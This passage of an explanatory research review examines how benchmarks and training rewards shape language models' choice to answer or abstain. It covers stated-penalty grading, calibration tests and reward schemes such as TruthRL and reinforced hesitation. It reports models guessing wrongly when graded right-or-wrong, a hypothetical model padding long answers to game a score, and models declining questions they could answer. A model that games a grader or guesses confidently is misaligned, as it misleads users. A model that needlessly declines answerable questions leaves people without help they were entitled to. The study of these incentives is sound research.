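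The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 to write the questions could favour OpenAI's models. GPT-5 had a low score on the index at launch, so there is no sign of a large effect, but a small one is possible.

Developers could also train on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the test private and checks whether models do better on the public part. When version 1.1 came out, the average difference across 86 models was only −0.2 points, which shows that the public questions were a fair sample. If developers train on them later, a gap between the two sets should appear.

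Testing models without web search is still useful because a model needs some knowledge to search well. The launch announcement gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never heard of it may search for the wrong phrase. But like SimpleQA, the test doesn't show whether a model that can search would do so when unsure.

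### Short answers and long ones

Every answer in AA-Omniscience is short, such as a name or a number, so a model either answers or abstains. In a long answer, a model makes many claims and can leave out the doubtful ones without abstaining altogether. Small error rates also add up in long answers. If a reply makes 20 independent claims that are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%.

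If a grader applied the net score to each claim in a long answer, adding a point for each true claim and subtracting one for each false claim, a model could raise its score by padding the answer with easy facts. It could also leave out the one fact the user needed without losing any points. A useful score for long answers therefore has to check for missing information as well as false statements.

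Two other Artificial Analysis tests do this. One is the legal test in which a serious hallucination reduces the score to zero. Its 120 private tasks cover 24 areas of law and come from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Three judges check each document against a list of criteria and the source documents. In MLCR-AA, which asks questions about long medical records, at least two of three judges must agree that an answer is complete and doesn't contradict the record.

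These rules discourage some guesses but not others. Suppose a model has written a legal memo that meets every criterion so far and is 60% sure of one further fact. If the criteria don't require the fact, including it brings a 40% chance of losing all the credit, so the model should leave it out. If they do require it, the memo fails without it, so the model has nothing to lose by guessing, even though a lawyer would rather have a memo that said the fact needed checking.

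Both tests also give the model the documents that contain the facts, so they measure whether its answers are faithful to a source. AA-Omniscience measures whether the model declines to answer when it would otherwise give a wrong answer from memory. Neither kind of test measures how accurate a chatbot is when someone asks for a long explanation of a subject they don't know, without supplying any documents.

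## Test questions that state the penalty for a wrong answer

Models taking AA-Omniscience aren't told the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that is 60% sure of an answer can't work out whether to give it. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the size of the penalty in each question.

### The proposal

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests adding a sentence to each test question, like the instructions on some exams, that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. The sentence would also give the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and "I don't know" earns 0. A threshold of 0 is the same as binary grading, and the sentence would then tell the model to make its best guess.

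Researchers had deducted points for hallucinations before, but mostly without telling the models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge an exception, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* by Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025).

The proposal also covers tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench. If a model submits fixes for 100 software problems and 60 of them work, it scores 60 under binary grading. With a stated threshold of 0.75, each wrong fix loses 3 points, so the model would score 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. It would do better to submit only the fixes it is more than 75% sure of. Since a project can run its own tests and discard a fix that fails, the test-maker might state a low threshold instead.

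Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for stating the penalty. First, developers would not agree on a hidden penalty, because the ideal size depends on the problem, the product and the user. Second, grading with a stated penalty is fair even if its size is somewhat arbitrary, or even random.

The other reason is that a single model may then be the best at every threshold. The imaginary model from the first section has a confidence of 0.9 on 40 questions, 0.6 on 30 and 0.2 on 30. The table compares its scores with and without a stated threshold, and adds a second imaginary model that is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time.

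| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, always answers at 0.6 and above | 54 | 38 | 6 | −90 |
| First model, adjusts to the stated threshold | 60 | 38 | 24 | 0 |
| Second model, adjusts to the stated threshold | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The first model gets its best possible score in every column by adjusting its caution to the threshold. The second model still beats it in the first two columns because it knows more, but loses in the third because it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Stating a threshold removes the need to choose one level of caution for every purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that one model will score best at every threshold.

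### Behavioral calibration

Kalai and colleagues call this ability to adjust *behavioral calibration*. It requires the model to give the most useful reply that it is at least *t* confident in, but not to state a probability. A model that has learned only that someone was born in autumn should answer "in autumn" when the threshold is 0.9 and name a date when the threshold is 0. Confidence is otherwise hard to measure because a correct answer can be phrased in a huge number of ways, and the model's probability is spread across all of them.

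To audit behavioral calibration, a tester asks the same questions at several thresholds and compares the accuracy and error rates. Moon gives a convenient formula for the scale without negative numbers, on which an abstention earns *t*. Compared with a program that always abstains, a model gains

coverage × (accuracy on the questions it answers − *t*).

If *t* is 0.75, a model that answers 40% of the questions averages 0.02 points per question if 80% of its answers are right, and −0.06 points if 60% are.

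Moon also uses two checks that need no answer key. Coverage must not rise as the threshold rises, and a model must not answer a question at a strict threshold if it declined that question at a looser one. Both checks assume that the threshold doesn't change how confident the model is. Passing them doesn't prove compliance, since a program that always abstains passes both.

### Four frontier models fall below zero

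The preprint left open whether existing models have this ability. The version in *Nature* tested it, as Moon reports. In that version, the model is told that an abstention earns *t*, whereas the preprint's wording deducts points for errors. The test covered Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a program that always abstains. The table gives their average points per question on the penalty scale, where that program scores 0. The last column is calculated from the scores. With a penalty of 9, for example, a model that averages −1.50 must have gotten at least 1.50/9, or about 17%, of the questions wrong.

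| Model | Score at 0.75 | Score at 0.9 | Share of all questions it got wrong at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | At least 17% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | At least 15% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | At least 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | At least 11% |

A well-calibrated model that followed the rule at 0.9 would answer few of these hard questions and get at most about one in ten of those answers wrong.

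Faulty questions explain little of this. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, and correcting them could add at most 0.12 points per question at the 0.75 threshold and 0.30 at 0.9. That might raise Gemini 3 Pro's score just above zero at 0.75, but no model would score above zero at 0.9.

The scores can't show why the models did badly. A model might ignore the threshold, or it might follow the threshold but be 95% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time. Telling these explanations apart takes experiments that vary the threshold, the wording and the information the model has.

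### Wording matters more than the threshold

Moon ran such experiments on 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three stages of post-training in each of four open model families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The experiments used 1,000 short factual questions, half from the trivia set TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

Moon used the wording from *Nature*, and on 500 of the questions also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the share of questions on which the models abstained. The last two rows show larger models that Moon tested as an extra.

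| Model | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 | Line added, no rule | Line added, 0.5 | Line added, 0.75 | Line added, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the checkpoints' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to a stricter 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

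A rate of 93% leaves little room to rise, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and their abstention rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the line, the average checkpoint declined about one question in seven at some threshold but answered it at a stricter one. The final version of OLMo 3 did this on 40% of questions. Some of the abstentions may not have been deliberate. A language model graded the replies, and more than a third of those it counted as abstentions under the plain rule didn't open by declining to answer.

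Rephrasing the rule also had a large effect. At a threshold of 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions when the rule stated the points for each outcome, as in the preprint, and on 35% and 10% under two other paraphrases. They abstained on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and only told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

Commercial models also respond unevenly to that kind of permission. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models PopQA questions and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Meta's small Llama 3 model 0.2%.

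The I-CALM prompt asks for the model's confidence, states the points for each outcome, and lists five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With the full prompt, 36% of the answers GPT-5 mini chose to give were false. Removing only the points raised that share to 43%, and removing only the principles raised it to 42%, so the principles lowered it about as much as the points did.

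Explicit instructions to abstain help even when abstaining is obviously the right decision. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A wrong choice lost 1 point and an abstention scored 0, so abstaining was always best. For each model, they looked at the questions it had answered correctly every time in the original test. When the prompt gave only the points, Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked a wrong option 31% of the time. When the prompt also told it to abstain if no option was valid, the rate fell to 9%. With the added instruction, the rate was still 10% for GPT-5 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 5.

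### Raising the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the largest range of penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, and told them that a wrong answer would lose from 0.1 to 100 points. The break-even confidence therefore ranged from 9% to 99%, but the models' abstention rates hardly changed.

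The models also stated their confidence in each answer, so the researchers could check whether each decision to answer or abstain matched it. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, but GPT-5-nano's decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's decisions matched 40% of the time.

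The prompt may be part of the reason, because it told the models to give their best answer but also let them abstain. A second version told them to abstain if their confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference.

Kim and Jung also found no effect when they raised the penalty from 0.5 points to 1 and then to 2. GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. This is a weak test, however, because a right answer would have earned 4 points, so the break-even confidence rose only from 11% to 33%. A model with almost no confidence in any option would abstain at all three penalties, and one with high confidence in a wrong option would choose it at all three.

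Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with more extreme penalties. Each time the model abstained, they made it guess to see whether it would have been right. The break-even confidence in the table comes from the general formula in the first section.

| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Break-even confidence | Would-be errors it declined to give | Would-be right answers it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
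| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Above 100% | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 changed almost nothing. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a clear effect, but it was still much too small. When abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, a model should never answer, even if it is certain, but GPT-5 mini still gave two thirds of the right answers it had.

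This seems to conflict with Moon, because the threshold in the *Nature* wording is itself the reward for abstaining, and raising it had no effect. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. Moon also raised the reward only from 0.5 to 0.9, while Zong and colleagues raised it a hundredfold.

Stating a confidence threshold without any points has worked better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They told four models to answer only if they were more than *T*% confident, and otherwise to choose a fifth option, asking an all-knowing model for advice. They varied *T* from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

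Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o abstained far too often. According to a rule the researchers fitted to its choices, at a confidence of 80% it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only about 46%. Moon reports that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Abstaining at that threshold can't be right for any question with four options, because even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being correct. GPT-4o was offered perfect advice if it abstained, which may have made abstaining more attractive than saying "I don't know" would be.

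GPT-4o and Qwen 80B gave their own confidence too much weight compared with the threshold, and Gemma 3 27B gave it too little. Only DeepSeek weighed the two about equally. Gemma 3's results also depend partly on which prompt the researchers selected. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept one under which it always abstained when the threshold was 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had hardly abstained in an earlier part of the study.

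### Combining confidence with the rule

According to Moon, a model can follow a stated threshold only if it can abstain, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. A model that can do each of these may still fail to do them together.

Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the most extreme version of their test, a right answer to a GPQA question earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers removed the question and kept the gamble, asking the models to pick one of four boxes or decline, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. This is evidence that they could reason about the odds but mostly didn't when they also had to answer a science question.

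Some of the models' written reasoning was wrong. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, one reply gave a confidence of 95% but concluded that the risk outweighed the gain. At that confidence, answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

In one test, Moon supplied the missing estimate by telling the models how likely an answer was to be right. The test used 50 questions, and the answer was always the model's own earlier one. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9, so the score measures how much less likely it was to answer at the stricter threshold. To remove any general shift, Moon subtracted the corresponding change for probabilities such as 20% and 95%, where both thresholds call for the same decision. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 out of 1.

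The question may again be part of the problem. When Moon removed the question from the prompt and referred only to an unnamed quiz answer, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with the question present, but it barely changed its abstention rate when it had to judge its own answers. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt, so the test doesn't cleanly isolate how they use the threshold.

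Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues show that confidence still drives abstention in these models. They changed Gemma 3's internal activity along a direction that separates questions it was confident about from those it wasn't. Pushing towards low confidence made it abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. Models don't necessarily apply their confidence strictly, though. When GPT-4o could abstain as it liked, it declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything.

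### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can estimate its chance of being right but can't apply the rule, a program can apply it instead. Moon made each checkpoint answer every question, then used the same fresh-conversation check as before to get the probability the checkpoint assigned to its answer being correct. These raw probabilities were unreliable. At a threshold of 0.75, a program that used them scored 0.65, while always abstaining scores 0.75.

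Moon therefore adjusted the probabilities using questions with known answers, so that answers rated at 0.7 would be right about 70% of the time. The program released an answer only if its adjusted probability was above the threshold. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The gain is the number of points per question above what always abstaining would earn, on the scale where an abstention earns *t*.

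| Threshold | Answered, with the line | Right, with the line | Gain, with the line | Answered, with the program | Right, with the program | Gain, with the program | Gain from perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | +0.025 | 46% | 71% | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | +0.008 | 17% | 82% | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | −0.005 | 4% | 89% | +0.001 | +0.047 |

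By design, the program answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. It was clearly better at 0.5, mostly because it answered more questions, including many that the checkpoints had needlessly declined. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. At 0.9 both methods scored within 0.01 points of always abstaining.

The program failed when Moon adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied the same adjustment to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and scored 0.066 below always abstaining. When Moon adjusted them on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. A developer rarely knows how users' questions will compare with the ones used for the adjustment. The adjustment also requires enough questions with known answers. For OLMo 3 at 0.75, 100 were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200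 were enough.

Without such an adjustment, overconfidence remains a problem. Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.517 to −0.169 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.688 to −0.004. (They divided the scores by 1 plus the penalty, which puts them in the same units as the gains in the table.) All ten models improved but still scored below a program that always abstains. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, so the rule let through many answers that it should have stopped.

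A model can also do the whole calculation if a program divides it into separate prompts. Wu and colleagues had each model answer the question, then estimate its confidence, then decide whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, this raised the average score on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31, and on the easier MMLU from −0.36 to just above zero. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt barely helped. But when a right answer earned 8 points and the penalty was 1, separate prompts lowered the average GPQA score from 0.40 to 0.36, because the models declined questions they should have attempted.

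Zong and colleagues found that whether a good prompt or an outside rule worked better depended on the model. They compared the full I-CALM prompt with a cut-off on stated confidence, set so that each model answered the same number of questions under both methods. The cut-off gave fewer false answers for GPT-5 mini (32% against 36%), while the prompt gave fewer for Llama 3 (52% against 57%). There was hardly any difference for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

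### Do frontier models behave like small ones?

Moon's checkpoints have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and there are signs that size helps. In all three families where Moon tested two sizes, the larger model responded more to a stated probability, with the score rising from 0.01 to 0.25 in OLMo 2 and from 0.15 to 0.46 in Qwen3. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters was the only model in the study to score clearly above always abstaining under the plain rule at 0.75.

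On the 200 SimpleQA Verified questions that Moon used for comparison, none of the four final checkpoints abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. The four frontier models in the *Nature* trial did abstain more as the threshold rose, so Moon's strongest finding, that the threshold has no effect, probably doesn't hold for large models. The weaker finding, that models don't follow the threshold properly, holds for all four frontier models.

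Other evidence from commercial models is mixed. Wang and colleagues' flat results include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but these are the cheaper models in their families. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and GPQA, with penalties of up to 100 points. According to Moon, the stated penalties only partly changed abstention. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest models of late 2026.

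Newer models may do better without taking the threshold into account. Gemini 4 Carbon got 59% right and 5% wrong on AA-Omniscience. If it behaved the same way at every threshold, it would still score 59 − 9 × 5 = 14 points per 100 questions at a threshold of 0.9, more than a program that always abstains. Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and 22% wrong, would score −130. A high score at one threshold is therefore not evidence of behavioral calibration. Testing for that requires asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether the answers change.

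Models don't yet follow stated thresholds, but that isn't a reason to leave them out, because a test that every model already passed would give developers no incentive to improve. The effect of wording is a more serious objection. If two paraphrases of the same rule can produce abstention rates of 10% and 35%, a leaderboard that used only one of them could rank models by how they respond to that phrasing. Test-makers could reduce this risk by asking each question in several wordings as well as at several thresholds, though that would multiply the cost of running the test.

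## Training models with a reward for abstaining

Models mostly fail to follow a confidence threshold that appears only in the prompt. Developers can instead change the training reward so that "I don't know" no longer earns the same as a wrong answer. Several research groups have tried this since September 2025, mostly on small open models. Some also trained a second copy of the same model under binary grading, a comparison missing from the studies of GPT-4 and Tulu 3.

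### The break-even rule in training

A developer can train a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, *r* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the graders' scale without negative numbers, with *r* in place of *t*, so the model does best by answering only when *p*, its chance of being right, is above *r*. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adjusts *r* to control how often a model gives up, which the model can do partway through its reasoning.

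Many studies deduct a point for a wrong answer instead of giving it 0. If abstaining earns a reward of *r*, the break-even confidence is then (1 + *r*)/2, so with a reward of 0.3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 65% confidence, rather than 30%.

GRPO, a training method that compares several replies to the same question, applies the rule without needing the model to state *p*. If a group of eight replies has two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average reward with *r* = 0.5 is 0.31. The abstention earns 0.5, so training makes it more likely and makes the wrong answers less likely. A single abstention beats the average whenever *r* is above the share of right answers among the other replies, here 2/7 or 29%. That share is a rough estimate of *p* for the question.

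However, a user sees only one reply, so the model has to learn to recognise the kind of question it used to fail on.

### The same model under two rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from the CRAG test. One copy earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which is binary grading on a different scale. The other earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so its break-even confidence was 50%. The table gives averages over CRAG and three question sets that the model had not trained on. The abstention shares are 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers.

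| Setting | Copy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | Before training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| From memory | Binary reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| From memory | Three-way reward | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| With retrieved documents | Before training | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| With retrieved documents | Binary reward | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| With retrieved documents | Three-way reward | 44% | 19% | 37% |

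This experiment is the most direct evidence that training on right-or-wrong scores produces hallucination, the last step of the argument about grading. When the model worked from memory, the binary reward eliminated abstention and raised the share of wrong answers by ten percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern. With documents to consult, the model trained with the binary reward also stopped abstaining, but it made fewer errors than before training because it got much better at finding the answer. The training run consisted of factual questions, whereas developers mix many kinds of training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a commercial model's guessing comes from such rewards.

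When answering from memory, the three-way copy gave about six fewer right answers per 100 questions than the binary copy, and 43 fewer wrong ones. The binary copy must therefore have been right on only about one in eight of the questions that the three-way copy skipped, compared with 37% overall. This suggests that the three-way copy mostly skipped questions it would probably have gotten wrong.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that 0 gives the best balance. That conclusion depends on their use of the net score, which has the same break-even confidence as a reward of 0. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the copy trained with a reward of 0.5 would have come first, at about 3 points per 100 questions against −2.

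Learning to abstain did not harm mathematical performance in the copy trained with the three-way reward. It solved 85% of the GSM8K school problems, slightly more than before training, and abstained on under 3%. Another copy learned to abstain by imitation. The researchers asked the original model each training question 256 times, replaced the answer with "I don't know" if every attempt failed, and trained the copy to reproduce the results. This copy declined 91% of the GSM8K problems, though the original model could solve 83% of them.

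### Rewarding "I don't know" as much as a right answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a more generous reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). During training, another language model compares each reply with passages from relevant web pages. The reply earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts the passages and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a right answer. In the notation above, *r* is 1, so a model that followed the reward alone would answer only when it was certain.

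To prevent constant abstention, they also penalize the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The training objective is

reward − *β* × (divergence from the original model),

where the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues reason that the cheapest way to earn the reward is to keep answers the model is confident in and abstain on the rest.

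The penalty alone looks too weak to stop the model from always abstaining. If the original model abstains on a question 8% of the time, switching to constant abstention produces a divergence of ln(1/0.08), or about 2.5. With *β* at 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B, the penalty is 0.0025. Abstaining would then be the better choice unless the model was more than 99% sure of its answer. This calculation is idealised, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. As a second safeguard, they stopped training if the model's score on any of ten tests of general ability fell by more than 10%.

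After training, the model was far from abstaining on every question. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the factual questions of PopQA and the science questions of GPQA. The figures for right answers, and for abstentions before training, were calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

| Test | Copy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
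| PopQA | Before training | 20% | 71% | 8% | 22.3% |
| PopQA | After training | 18% | 27% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA | Before training | 49% | 50% | 1% | 49.4% |
| GPQA | After training | 44% | 28% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

After training, the model gave about two fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions on PopQA. When a prompt forced it to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, about the same as before training. It would therefore have answered only about one in 20 of the declined questions correctly. On GPQA, the same calculation gives about one in six, which is worse than the one in four expected from guessing randomly among four options.

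The habit of abstaining also carried over from the ordinary chatbot requests used in training to quiz questions, where the prompt only told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The model averaged 62.2 on the ten general tests, compared with 61.6 before training.

In long answers, one false claim loses the whole reward, so adding a claim can never raise the expected reward and may lower it. Training cut the average number of claims in the model's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. There is a risk that a model will earn the reward by saying very little. In one comparison, a *β* of 0.001 led to short, uninformative replies, and a *β* of 0.003 prevented this.

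### What a larger penalty costs

Unlike these two experiments, *Honesty over Accuracy* varied the score for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained separate copies of a model with error penalties from 0 to 10, always scoring an abstention as 0. They call this method reinforced hesitation. They also took the questions that each copy usually skipped and measured how often the copy trained without a penalty got them right.

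The first five rows of the table cover Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH competition problems. The others cover Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Test | Error penalty | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Skipped questions that the no-penalty copy got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
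| MATH | 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 34% |
| MATH | 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| MATH | 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 55% |
| MATH | 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75% |
| MedMCQA | 0 | 0% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% | – |
| MedMCQA | 1 | 50% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% | 38% |
| MedMCQA | 2 | 67% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% | 44% |
| MedMCQA | 5 | 83% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% | 48% |

On MATH, a penalty of 1 almost halved the errors and lost fewer than one right answer per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 avoided nine wrong answers but lost 26 right ones. The copy trained with that penalty skipped problems that the no-penalty copy solved three times out of four, a success rate too low to make answering worthwhile at a penalty of 10.

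The medical results are less encouraging, and they matter more for hallucination because these questions depend on recall. With a penalty of 1, the model gave 28 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 18 fewer right ones. The no-penalty copy got 38% of the skipped questions right. It would have got 50% right if the penalized copy had skipped questions at random, so the choice of which to skip was only somewhat better than chance. The medical model was also the smaller of the two, so the subject may not be the only reason for the difference.

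The medical copies were still cautious on MedQA, a different exam with long descriptions of patients' cases. With a penalty of 2, they were right on 73% of the questions they attempted there, compared with 75% on MedMCQA.

Mohamadi and colleagues recovered some of the lost answers by giving each problem to the most cautious MATH copy first and, whenever a copy abstained, passing the problem to the next most cautious, ending with the copy with no penalty. This got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. Leaving out the last copy gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the penalty-1 copy alone.

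Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining instead. They fixed the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and trained Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with the option to abstain | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
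| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Higher rewards led to more abstention and fewer errors, but the untrained model, when given the option to abstain, had about as good a net score as any trained model. With a reward of 0.3, training led to 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

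### Collapse into constant abstention

A model may stop answering altogether if the incentive to abstain is strong enough. Jha and colleagues' smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, never abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstained 78% of the time when the reward was 0, and abstained on every question when the reward was 0.3. In Mohamadi and colleagues' medical experiment, the copy with a penalty of 10 declined to answer more than 99% of questions.

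A model that always abstains has not necessarily been trained badly. The medical copy needed 91% confidence to answer, but even the most selective of the other copies was right on only 87% of the questions it attempted, so abstaining was close to the best the medical copy could do. The same was true of Granite. If the copy trained with a reward of 0 had received 0.3 for each abstention, it would have averaged 0.32 per question, barely more than the 0.30 for never answering. A model with too little knowledge for the chosen penalty should abstain, and the remedy is a smaller penalty or a more knowledgeable model.

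A run on logic puzzles, by contrast, was a real failure of training. When trained with a penalty of 20, Qwen3-1.7B collapsed into constant abstention and so scored 0. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 per question under the penalty of 20, so the model could have learned a much better policy. That copy almost collapsed too, abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 of its training, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%.

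GRPO helps explain why some runs don't recover. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all the same and there is no right answer for training to make more likely. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) argues that the drift penalty can fail along with the reward. A safeguard like the one in Binary RAR may therefore stop working when it is needed.

The same problem can occur when a model almost never abstains. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of MATH problems. A group of eight replies almost never contained an abstention, so the reward for abstaining rarely applied, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then trained Granite to imitate examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, the examples taught the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. After further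 training with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of MATH problems, got 26% wrong and got 35% right. The copy that skipped the imitation stage got 34% wrong and 66% right.

### Training one model for every threshold

Training a separate copy for each penalty is expensive, and a developer would rather have one model that adjusts to the penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to produce one by training Qwen3-4B on the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. For each mathematics problem they drew a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, wrote it into the prompt and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, including 0, where it should always answer.

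Mohamadi and colleagues found much the same on MATH, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 stated in the prompt. Their model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the smallest penalty to the largest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. They argue that a model that ignores the stated penalty is in effect trained with a single penalty equal to the average. A copy trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model trained on all five.

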